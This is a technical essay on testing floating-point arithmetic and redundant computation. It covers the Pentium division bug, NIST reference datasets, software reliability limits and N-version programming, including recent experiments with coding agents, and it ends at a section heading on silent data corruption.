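In *fyi*, Bierman (1995) forwarded the announcement of UCBTEST's first release, which included results from 16 runs on various computers. One Sun workstation passed all 56 tests. A Pentium with the division bug passed 52 of 70, and a corrected Pentium passed only 54. Someone unaware of the bug would have had to pick out two relevant failures from 18, many of which could have come from the compiler or the wrong test settings.

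John Hauser's TestFloat compares a machine's arithmetic with SoftFloat, his own software implementation of IEEE arithmetic. *Berkeley TestFloat Release 3e* (Hauser, 2018) says that the inputs mix simple bit patterns with weighted random numbers and cover all the boundary cases, including zeros, infinities, NaNs and subnormal numbers. TestFloat may try millions of cases for one operation, and it compares the exception flags as well as the numbers.

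The reference can also be wrong. *History of Berkeley SoftFloat, to Release 3e* (Hauser, 2018) lists repairs to SoftFloat's square roots in 1998 and 2017. Before the 2017 repair, a double-precision root could be wrong in its last digit, and a quadruple-precision root in many of its lower digits. Hauser tests SoftFloat against a simpler and slower implementation, which is unlikely to contain the same mistakes. But this comparison reveals a bug only if the test inputs trigger it, and Hauser warns that TestFloat is not very good at finding hard cases for division and square roots.

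### NIST's reference datasets

Testing statistical software requires reference results for whole calculations, such as fitting a line to data. In the late 1990s NIST published the Statistical Reference Datasets, a collection of problems with certified answers. For standard deviations and linear regression, its staff calculated with 500 digits and published 15. Nonlinear regression relies on repeated approximation, so they required at least two different algorithms to agree and published 11 digits. Users run their own software on the data and count how many digits match the certified answers.

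One dataset has 1,001 values. The first is 10,000,000.2, and the rest alternate between 10,000,000.1 and 10,000,000.3. The mean m is 10,000,000.2 and the standard deviation is exactly 0.1. Many textbooks give a shortcut for the variance, the square of the standard deviation:

variance = (sum of x² − n × m²)/(n − 1).

Here both terms in the numerator are about 10¹⁷, and their true difference is 10. Double-precision numbers of that size are 16 apart, so a program that rounds both terms to double precision gets a multiple of 16, possibly zero or negative, instead of 10. Subtracting the mean from each value before squaring avoids the cancellation and gives about eight correct digits. Converting the data to binary loses the remaining digits.

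Bruce McCullough and Berry Wilson tested Microsoft Excel 97 on NIST's datasets and published the results in 1999. On one dataset, Excel's standard deviation had no correct digits, because Excel used a shortcut formula that loses accuracy when the values vary little compared with their mean. Most users would never have noticed the problem, since the formula works well when the values vary more. McCullough and Wilson advised people not to use Excel for statistical work, and Microsoft changed the formula in Excel 2003.

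### Choosing which inputs to test

Even with a perfect reference, a tester can't try every pair of double-precision inputs. Two double-precision numbers contain 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible pairs. At a billion pairs per second, testing one operation would take about 10²² years. Exhaustive testing is practical for the short formats used in AI. An 8-bit format has only 65,536 pairs, and bfloat16 has about 4.3 billion, which could be tested in about four seconds at the same speed.

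For larger formats, testers have to choose a sample. Suppose an operation gives a wrong result for a fraction p of its inputs. A random test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so N independent tests find it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a billion, the chances are:

| Random tests | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 3 billion | 95% |

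A faulty GPU can pass a short stress test for the same reason. The formula also implies that if N random tests all pass, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. A perfect score on an AI benchmark of 1,000 questions would therefore be consistent with almost 3 errors per 1,000 similar questions.

Sampling evenly also misses the inputs most likely to cause trouble. Only two of the 2⁶⁴ double-precision bit patterns represent zero, so a billion random patterns have roughly a one in ten billion chance of including one. Yet a divider must handle zero as a special case, which a designer can easily get wrong. Verdonk, Cuyt and Verschaeren (2001), in *A Precision- and Range-Independent Tool for Testing Floating-Point Arithmetic I*, note that a flawed square-root routine may round incorrectly so rarely that random testing has practically no chance of catching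 it. They combined the existing sets of hard cases and added about 5,500 of their own.

One program tested was FMLIB, a library for high-precision arithmetic. Its author had stated that, when rounding to nearest, FMLIB would round at most one in a thousand random results incorrectly. The failure rate on the new tests was much higher, as expected from a collection of hard cases, so it should not be used to estimate how often FMLIB fails in ordinary use. The tests also revealed errors when FMLIB rounded towards zero, and its author planned to fix both modes in the next release.

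More tests or a better reference won't help if the tester shares the designer's mistake. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) quotes Vaughan Pratt's explanation of how testers could overlook the missing entries in the Pentium's division table. Anyone who believed that the chip could never use those entries would have no reason to test them. Faster machines or better-chosen cases can make up for a shortage of inputs, and an independent calculation can replace a missing reference, but a shared mistake requires tests that do not rely on the designer's assumptions. Kahan wrote such a test for this type of division. It concentrates on inputs near the boundaries between table entries, whether or not anyone expects errors there.

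### Testing life-critical software

Some software must be so reliable that even well-chosen tests cannot provide enough evidence that it is. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. At that limit, one copy would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114,000 years, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

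Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to test whether developers could shorten this by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first bug was removed and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued and the system processed ten inputs per second, developers would need to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

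Separate teams can also write three versions of the program and use the majority result. If each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about 3 × 10⁻¹² of runs. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ joint failures per hour. If the failures are not independent, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour.

Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible test can establish independence at this level. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

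They make one exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input per day, tested at ten inputs per second, would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. The exception does not cover aircraft controls, which process ten or more inputs per second.

Later writers have mostly accepted these limits but disagreed about what to do. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is still worthwhile where possible, and gives an example. Because measurement is not practical for every system, safety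 standards are unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby later proposed combining testing with other evidence to support claims of lower failure rates. Their system has a complex main channel and a backup simple enough that it might contain no faults. Suppose testing shows that the main channel fails on at most one demand in a thousand, and analysis of the backup leaves a one in a thousand chance that it contains a fault. The system can fail only if the main channel fails and the backup is faulty, so multiplying the two figures gives at most one failure per million demands. This avoids assuming that two faulty programs fail independently. But the second figure is a judgement about how good the analysis is, and people can be wrong about both channels for the same reason, such as a mistake in the specification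 they share.

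## The Pentium division bug

Intel released the Pentium, a processor for personal computers, in 1993. It divided about twice as fast as Intel's previous chip, the 486, because it looked up each part of an answer in a built-in table. Because of a mistake in the table, the Pentium returned a wrong quotient for about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. The error sometimes began at the fifth significant digit, and the chip gave no warning. Intel's tests before the release missed the fault. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found it in 1994 because he was checking his own results in several ways.

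### Division with a choice of digits

In the long division taught at school, each digit of the quotient must be exactly right before the next step. The 486 divided this way in binary, producing one bit of the quotient per step. The Pentium divides in base 4, producing two bits per step. Its method is called SRT division after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s. The quotient digits are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With these digits, the chip never has to multiply by 3, which is slower than multiplying by 2 because doubling a binary number only shifts it one place.

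Negative digits also let a later digit correct an earlier one that was too large. In decimal, 174 divided by 6 is 29, so the first digit should be 2. Someone who chose 3 instead would subtract 180 and have −6 left. The next digit would then be −1, and 30 − 1 is 29.

The Pentium first scales the dividend p and the divisor d to lie between 1 and 2. It sets p₀ = p, and at each step it chooses a digit qₖ and calculates the next remainder:

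pₖ₊₁ = 4(pₖ − qₖd).

The quotient is q₀ + q₁/4 + q₂/16 + … If every remaining digit is 2, they add up to 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3. This is the most they can contribute, so the method works only while the remainder stays between −8/3 and 8/3 times d. A digit keeps the next remainder within these limits if pₖ/d is within 2/3 of that digit. The ranges of pₖ/d that allow neighboring digits overlap, so when pₖ/d is between 4/3 and 5/3, for example, both 1 and 2 are valid.

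Suppose the chip divides 1.75 by 1.25. The correct answer is 1.4. The table shows the running total for three choices of the first digit.

| First digit | Next three digits | After two digits | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −2, 2 | 1.5 | 1.375 | 1.40625 |
| 2 | −2, −2, 2 | 1.5 | 1.375 | 1.40625 |
| 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.65625 |

Starting with 1 or 2 makes no difference after the second digit, but starting with 0 gives a wrong quotient, because the later digits can never bring the total above 2/3. SRT division can only make up for a choice between two valid digits. Edelman calls it a popular misconception that it can correct any wrong digit.

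### The five bad cells

Calculating pₖ/d exactly would itself require a division, so the Pentium looks up the digit in a table, using the first seven bits of the remainder and the first four of the divisor. The table therefore has 2¹¹, or 2,048, entries. Some entries are for remainders too large or too small to occur in a correct division, and Intel filled these with 0. Five entries that a correct division can reach, at the upper edge of the region for the digit 2, also held 0 when they should have held 2.

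A full-length division takes 34 steps. If the chip used all the cells equally often, more than one division in twenty would hit a bad cell. The actual rate was far lower because of how the Pentium subtracts.

Ordinary addition is slow because a carry may have to pass through every digit, as in 99,999 + 1. The Pentium uses a carry-save adder, which stores the carries separately. In decimal, it would add 58 and 67 by storing the digit sums as 15 and the carries as 110, and add these to get 125 only at the end. The chip therefore holds each remainder as two numbers. To find a row in the table, it adds only their leading bits. The bits it ignores can add up to almost two rows, so the lookup is sometimes one row too low. A well-designed table allows for this by holding a digit that is valid either way.

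Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, simulated the divider with the flawed table. Where two digits were valid, Intel had generally stored the larger one, which subtracts more from the remainder and keeps it away from the upper edge. With an ordinary adder, no division would have reached a bad cell. With the carry-save adder, a lookup that lands one row low can return the smaller valid digit, and after several such lookups the remainder can reach one of the five bad cells.

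Edelman proved that the chip can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly below it. It can reach that lower cell in a way that leads to the bad one only when both halves of the remainder contain a run of 1s among the ignored bits. Such runs build up only if the divisor has a run of 1s too. Its first four binary places must form one of five patterns, and the next six must all be 1s. About one random divisor in 200 meets these conditions, and even then few dividends cause an error. The runs take so long to build up that the first eight base-4 digits of the quotient are always correct.

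The best-known example is 4195835/3145727:

| | Quotient |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.3338204491362410025 |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.3337390689020375894 |

Multiplying the flawed quotient by 3145727 gives 4195579 instead of 4195835, which leaves a remainder of 256. The bad table cell explains the size of this remainder. At the ninth step, the scaled divisor is about 1.5 and the remainder is just under 4. The correct digit is 2, which would leave 4 × (4 − 3), or about 4. The table supplies 0 instead, so the chip subtracts nothing and gets almost 16. Its register holds only values from −8 to 8, so the result wraps around to about 0. The chip has lost 4 from the remainder, and it continues dividing.

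By then the chip has multiplied the remainder by 4 eight times, or by 65,536 in total. It has also divided the original dividend by 4,194,304 to bring it between 1 and 2. The lost 4 therefore represents 4 × 4,194,304/65,536, or 256, in the original dividend. Multiplying the quotient by the divisor to check a result takes much less work than dividing again, and the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Hal Wasserman later proposed that programs make such checks as they run.

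### How Nicely found the error

Nicely was counting twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. He was adding up their reciprocals too, a sum that approaches a limit called Brun's constant. He began the work in 1993 on a group of personal computers with 486 processors and added a Pentium in March 1994.

Nicely distrusted personal computers from the start. In *Enumeration to 1e14 of the twin primes and Brun's constant* (1995), he explains that his program also counted all primes, which he didn't need for the project, so that he could compare the counts with published ones. The program calculated each reciprocal twice, once in floating-point arithmetic with 19 significant digits and once with a package that used whole-number arithmetic to give 26 decimals, and later 53.

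On 13 June 1994, Nicely's count of primes below 2 × 10¹³ disagreed with the published figure. He searched about 3,000 lines of his own code and found that the Borland compiler was also producing faulty instructions. For a while he believed this fully explained the discrepancy. He finished a corrected program on 10 September, restarted the calculation from zero and ran every part of it on two machines.

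On 4 October, the new comparison showed that the sums from the Pentium and from his wife's 486 for the first trillion whole numbers differed by far more than rounding could explain. He repeatedly halved the range until he isolated a single pair of twin primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443. The Pentium was getting 1/824,633,702,441 wrong after the eighth significant digit.

Calculating each reciprocal in two number formats had not revealed the fault. The whole-number package still used floating-point arithmetic in a few places, so its reciprocals were also wrong, though by less. Nicely (2011) recalls in *Pentium FDIV flaw* that the two sums on the Pentium differed by less than the rounding error he expected. This was a common-mode failure, since both methods used the Pentium's divider, which was different from the 486's.

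Nicely still had to show that the processor was to blame. He turned off the compiler's optimisations, and the error remained. At one point it also appeared when he thought he had disabled the Pentium's floating-point unit, which pointed away from the chip, but he later concluded that he had failed to disable it. The remaining tests took less than a week:

- On 17 October a colleague's new Pentium, with a motherboard from another manufacturer, gave the same wrong answer.
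- By 19 October he had reproduced the error in another programming language and in a spreadsheet, which cleared the compiler. It disappeared when he disabled the floating-point unit.
- On 21 October a 486 with a PCI bus, the type of connection that some reports had blamed for corrupting data on Pentium machines, divided correctly.
- On 22 October a third Pentium, on display in an office supply shop, gave the wrong answer.

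Intel's technical support had no explanation, so on 30 October Nicely emailed about a dozen writers and computer magazines. Three days later an Intel manager told him the company had already found the fault in its own testing and had samples of a corrected chip. Nicely later concluded that the wrong count of primes in June had probably come from the Pentium's remainder instruction, which uses the same divider.

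He ran all his later calculations in duplicate, which caught faults unrelated to division. By late 1995 he had traced two discrepancies to defective memory chips that the machines' built-in error check had missed, and another to a disk failure that produced a large amount of wrong but plausible data. By 2011 he had encountered more than fifty other machine errors. In several of these cases, he suspected an error only because a second machine gave a different result.

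### Coe's reconstruction and the software patch

After Nicely's message spread online, a programmer named Andreas Kaiser had a Pentium calculate the reciprocals of about 25 billion random numbers and posted the 23 that failed. Tim Coe, who designed floating-point hardware at Vitesse Semiconductor, did not own a Pentium but worked out the chip's division method from this list, as he describes in *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*.

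In binary, all but two of the numbers had the same form. Each of these was a power of 2 times a value slightly less than 3, and the differences from 3 were related by powers of 4. This suggested that the chip multiplied its remainder by 4 at each step and so worked in base 4. The rarity of the failures suggested to Coe that the chip used a carry-save adder, because he knew that long matching runs of 1s in the two halves of a remainder arise only after a very particular sequence of steps.

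Coe wrote a program that simulated such a divider and searched for the smallest pair of whole numbers whose division should fail as early as possible. It predicted that 4195835/3145727 would go wrong. He drove to a computer shop, tried the division in the calculator program on a Pentium, and multiplied the result by 3145727. The product should have been 4195835, but it was off by 256.

Coe then helped Intel and the programmers Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler write a software patch. Before each division, the patch checks whether the divisor has a dangerous pattern. If so, it multiplies the dividend and divisor by 15/16, which leaves the quotient unchanged but moves the divisor to a safe column of the table.

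The patch had to recognise every dangerous divisor. Coe's experiments had produced failures with eight consecutive 1s after the opening pattern, but never with fewer. The group decided that experimental evidence wasn't good enough, and Coe and Peter Tang proved that at least six 1s were necessary. Coe later constructed a failing division with fewer than eight, which a patch based only on the experiments would have missed.

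### Why the tests missed it

Random tests could easily miss the fault. At one failure in nine billion divisions, the formula from the previous section gives a billion random tests about a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and 27 billion about a 95 per cent chance. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005; first published in 1995) converts this rate to one error per 75 minutes of continuous division, so a single Pentium could do 27 billion divisions in under four hours.

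The task was harder than that figure suggests. Designers test most of a chip's logic in simulation, which is much slower than running the chip itself, and they need an independent way to check each answer. Once finished chips existed, though, several hours of random divisions, each checked by multiplication, would probably have been enough. Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* reports that Intel had run more than a trillion test divisions by December 1994. About 110 of them should have failed.

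Each Pentium also contained circuitry to test its own table. Shirriff explains that one circuit generates the 11-bit inputs in a scrambled order, while another condenses the outputs into a 13-bit checksum. If a manufacturing defect changes an entry, the checksum will almost certainly be wrong. Chips with the division bug passed because their tables held the values Intel had intended, and the self-test did not independently calculate whether those values were right.

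Pratt also says that verifying an algorithm by hand has "negative value", because someone who has done it may feel so reassured that they see little point in having a computer check the proof. This may be too harsh as a general rule, since Coe and Tang's proof corrected a mistake that experiments had left in place. But after the Pentium bug, chip makers put much more effort into computer-checked proofs.

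### A faulty script or a wrong bound

Intel published its explanation on 30 November 1994 in a paper by H. P. Sharangpani and M. L. Barton. According to the paper, engineers generated the table and then wrote a script to transfer it to the chip's design, but an error in the script left out a few entries.

Shirriff tested this account by removing the metal layers from a Pentium, recording the pattern of transistors under a microscope and working out the contents of the table. He found sixteen missing entries instead of five, but the other eleven are harmless because no division reaches them. All sixteen lie along the upper edge of the region for 2, where a particular mathematical mistake would have caused omissions.

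The mistake concerns the allowance for the carry-save adder. The true remainder can be one row higher in the table than the row looked up, so where a digit is safe only up to a certain remainder, designers lower that boundary by one row, or 1/8. The upper boundary of the region for 2 should not be lowered, because it marks the largest remainder that can occur and the table must be filled up to it. Lowering it as well would leave out one cell in each of the table's 16 columns. Pratt had suspected this error in 1995 from the pattern of wrong answers alone.

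The physical evidence favours Shirriff's account, since a copying error would be unlikely to remove exactly these cells, but it can't show what Intel's engineers did. Shirriff suspects that Intel's statement was technically true but misleading, and that the "script" was the program that calculated the table. That reading of "script" doesn't fit Intel's wording well, because according to Intel's paper the script ran after the table had been generated.

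The two explanations call for different checks. If the script was at fault, comparing the chip's table with the original would have revealed the missing entries. If the bound was wrong, the two tables would have matched, and finding the error would have required working out the bound again or testing the divider's answers.

Robert Colwell, who led the design of Intel's next processor, gave a third account in a book. He wrote that engineers shrank the table late in the project, relying on a faulty proof that the change was safe. Shirriff doubts this, partly because Colwell says the original table came from the 486, which had no such table, and partly because the Pentium's table circuit still had eight unused rows that the engineers could have removed instead.

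Shirriff found that Intel repaired the table by filling all the unused cells above and below the active region with 2. This simplified the circuit, whereas Gwennap had reported at the time that Intel added a few terms to it. The circuit stores rectangular blocks of cells more efficiently than jagged edges, so the correct table needed only 74 rows of circuitry, down from 112 in the faulty one.

### Intel's and IBM's estimates

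Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. On 12 December 1994, IBM Research (1994) put the figure at once every 24 days, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. The companies agreed about how the chip behaved but made different assumptions about how people used it:

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error per division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
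| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

Intel's published figures don't quite match. At 1,000 divisions a day, one error in nine billion divisions means one error about every 25,000 years. The figure of 27,000 years fits a rate of one in ten billion, which Intel had quoted in early November.

Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely. IBM objected that ordinary decimal calculations produce divisors that can trigger the bug much more often than this assumption implied. For example, 4.1 − 1.1 in double precision gives 2.9999999999999996, which most programs display as 3. In binary, this number is 1.0 followed by a long run of 1s, multiplied by 2. IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 could trigger the bug and that, with such a divisor, one dividend in 100,000 would cause an error. In one of IBM's examples, a contract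 was worth $81,920 after tax over 22.5 months. The Pentium calculated the yearly income as $43,690.53, about 14 cents too low.

This disagreement accounts for only a factor of 90. Most of the gap comes from the number of divisions, where IBM's figure is 4,200 times Intel's. IBM assumed that a user spends 15 minutes a day recalculating spreadsheets at almost 5,000 divisions per second. Gwennap called this reasoning fallacious because recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions. The Pentium always gives the same answer to the same division, so repeating a correct one adds no risk. To match IBM's estimate, a user would have to divide millions of new pairs of numbers every day. Gwennap also pointed out that IBM sold processors that competed with Intel's.

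IBM had a better case on the distribution of numbers. Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* (1994) reports that Pratt, working independently of both companies, found error rates from one in 40 billion divisions to one in a few thousand. In one experiment, Pratt's program started with the number 1 and kept combining its results by random additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. About 50 million divisions produced 12 errors, more than a thousand times the rate for random data. Some of the wrong results were used in later calculations, which made about 1,700 more results wrong.

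Pratt used the term "bruised integers" for numbers such as 4.999999, which are slightly less than a whole number. When the Pentium divided two whole numbers below 100, each reduced by a millionth, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least a millionth. Shirriff considers such examples contrived and argues that anyone who starts with damaged numbers can't care much about accuracy. But the chip could add more error than the bruising did. Bruising 5/15 to 4.999999/14.999999 changes the correct value from 1/3 to 0.33333329, and the Pentium returned 0.333329, which is roughly a hundred times further from 1/3.

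Nicely thought Intel's estimate was optimistic but much more realistic than IBM's. He noted that about a million people had used Pentiums for over a year before he discovered the error, and none of them had noticed it. This is weak evidence that errors were rare, because a wrong quotient looks like any other number and few people check their divisions. A better test came from two public computers at his workplace, which kept their flawed chips for five years. Nobody claimed the reward offered for showing an error that the flaw had caused in ordinary work.

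The risk was higher for people who did a lot of numerical work. Gwennap calculated that an engineering program doing 100 million divisions a day would make about one error every three months. Many of these errors would change only the last few digits, but the user could not tell which results were affected.

### The replacement offer

At first, Intel tried to replace chips only for people who needed accurate division. Customers had to call a hotline and explain their work, and Intel asked for a $400 deposit to make sure they returned the old chip. Gwennap estimated that Intel had shipped four to five million flawed Pentiums and that replacing them all would cost more than $1 billion.

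The policy angered customers, partly because anyone with a flawed Pentium could easily demonstrate the fault by typing Coe's division into a spreadsheet and getting the wrong answer every time. Intel's estimates of how rarely this would happen in normal use did little to calm them, and IBM's decision to stop shipments increased the pressure on Intel.

On 20 December 1994, Intel offered to replace the flawed chips for all customers. Nicely thought this was right for public relations but wasteful, because he believed the flaw would affect fewer than 1 per cent of users and was not worth more than $100 million to correct. On 17 January 1995, Intel announced a $475 million charge against earnings to cover the cost.

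## Redundant computation: running it more than once and comparing

Nicely discovered the Pentium's error because a second computer disagreed with the first. Running a calculation on two machines and comparing the results is called duplication. A mismatch shows that at least one machine is wrong but not which one, and Nicely spent another two and a half weeks testing before he could trace the error to the processor. A third machine makes a majority vote possible. If one machine fails, the system uses the result the other two agree on, and the work continues with the right answer.

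### Voting among three machines

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out how much voting would help computers in spacecraft and military equipment, which nobody could repair during operation. Let R be the probability that one machine works for the whole job, and suppose that machines fail independently and the voter never fails. The system works if all three machines work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3R²(1 − R) because any of the three could be the one that failed. Adding these gives

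R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

If R is 0.9, this is 3 × 0.81 − 2 × 0.729 = 0.972, so voting cuts the chance of failure from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent. More reliable machines gain proportionally more. If R is 0.999, the chance of failure falls from one in a thousand to about three in a million. If R is 0.5, voting makes no difference, and below that it makes failure more likely, since two bad machines are then likely to outvote a good one.

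On a long mission, a 1960s computer could easily be too unreliable for voting to help. A computer with a constant failure rate has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting as long as its average time to failure, and voting among three such computers lowers the chance to 31 per cent. Lyons and Vanderkulk's solution was to divide the computer into parts, triplicate each part and vote after each one. With 60 parts, a single copy of each part has about a 98.3 per cent chance of lasting that long, and the whole triplicated machine has a 95 per cent chance.

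Voters can fail too. If the voting circuits for each part have a reliability of 0.999, the designer needs 67 parts instead of 60 to make the machine 95 per cent reliable. Reliability peaks at 98.8 per cent with 1,000 parts, because beyond that each extra voter adds more risk than it removes. At that peak, voters make up half the equipment, and the machine is about six times its original size.

### Faults that every copy shares

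These figures depend on the assumption that machines fail independently. Suppose instead that, with probability c, a shared fault makes every copy give the same wrong answer, and that otherwise each copy fails independently with probability q. Three copies then fail with probability

c + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³).

The second term shrinks as the designer adds copies, but the first does not change. With q = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the chances of failure are:

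| Copies | No shared fault | 1% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 1.3% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

No number of copies can bring the failure rate below c. Comparing the copies doesn't reveal the remaining failures either, because the results agree. Two flawed Pentiums, for example, would have given Nicely the same wrong reciprocal.

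### The Space Shuttle's computers

During launch, re-entry and landing, the Space Shuttle's control system had less than a second to recover from a computer failure. *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) describes how four identical computers running identical programs would handle these phases together. In each cycle, every computer adds up its critical commands and sends the total to the others. Each computer compares the totals, and together they vote on whether one of them has failed.

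The actuators that move the Shuttle's control surfaces provide a second, mechanical vote. Each has four channels that take commands from different computers and push on the same mechanism. If one channel keeps pushing against the others, the actuator bypasses it. A faulty computer can therefore send wrong commands for a while without affecting the flight.

After two failures, only two computers are left, and comparing them can reveal a third failure but not which computer failed. The computers also test themselves, but these tests miss some faults. If the crew shut down one of two disagreeing computers at random, they would choose correctly half the time. Sklaroff calculated that always choosing correctly would make the whole set 5.5 times less likely to fail.

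The comparison works only if healthy computers produce identical commands, so the designers had one computer request data from each sensor while the others listened. That way, all four received the same numbers. Software also synchronized the computers. Without these measures, small differences in data or timing would have made healthy computers produce different commands.

A bug in the common program could still have disabled all four computers at once. Sklaroff described the fifth computer as doing only non-critical work. By the time the Shuttle flew, NASA also used it as a backup during launch and landing, with flight software written by a different contractor.

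### Independently written programs

N-version programming applies the same idea to voting, as in the earlier example of three separately written programs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions two systems from the 1980s that each used a pair of programs. In the Airbus A310, if the two programs controlling the slats and flaps disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself and the pilots used backup procedures. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Two programs are enough in such cases because there is a safe response when they disagree.

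Supporters of the method generally assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. In two earlier experiments, researchers had counted an answer as correct whenever the versions agreed, so they could not have detected a mistake that the versions shared. Knight and Leveson designed their experiment, published in 1986, to test the assumption of independence directly.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same Pascal program without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared all 241 outputs from each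 run with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their measured rates, at least two would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). At least two actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

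The shared faults were subtle, and each occurred in versions from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes for angles near zero. For example, 0.002 radians is twice 0.001 radians, yet both cosines round to 1.00000. Other students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them was 180 degrees, or whether it was 0 degrees, but forgot to check for both. Two versions with this fault failed on 231 and 37 inputs, and all 37 were among the 231.

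Voting still helped. The average version failed about 700 times in a million, and the average group of three failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the system's reliability.

### The critics and later experiments

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected these results. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after they first presented the experiment.

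The critics argued that students following a casual process had made errors that rigorous development would have removed. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, compared with 27 per cent in an experiment by one of the critics, John Kelly, though they conceded that Kelly's inputs may have been harder. They also doubted that more testing would have removed the shared faults, because testers may overlook the same cases as programmers. In a study of eight programs, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to expose the faults that made programs fail together.

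Avizienis and Michael Lyu pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams wrote the same program in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for this. The 64-page UCLA specification also dictated many of the algorithms, so the programs had little room to differ. The most telling reply came from a NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included Kelly and which also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

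Another former student, Mark Joseph, objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. They counted it as a failure when two of three versions gave different wrong answers, even though the voter would then find no majority and pass on no wrong result. They replied that by Joseph's definition, a program that stopped every time it ran would be perfectly reliable. Joseph's definition suits a railway, which can treat a missing majority as a red signal, but not an aircraft that needs an answer in the middle of a landing.

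In 1990, Leveson, Knight and two colleagues compared voting with self-checks, which are tests that a program runs on its own results as it runs. They asked 24 programmers to add self-checks to existing versions of the missile program. The checks exposed faults that voting among 28 versions on a million inputs had missed, because they tested intermediate results, while voting compared only final ones. However, some programmers wrote much better checks than others, and many checks raised false alarms.

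N-version programming remained rare, partly because writing several versions of a program cost several times as much as writing one. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents based on 23 language models and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

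Many of these programs contained the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given radius, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 also contains them. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. In 146 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

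Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. When two of the three shared a mistake, they outvoted the third, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 programming problems, where three-version voting gave only 43 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

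### Silent data corruption in AI training

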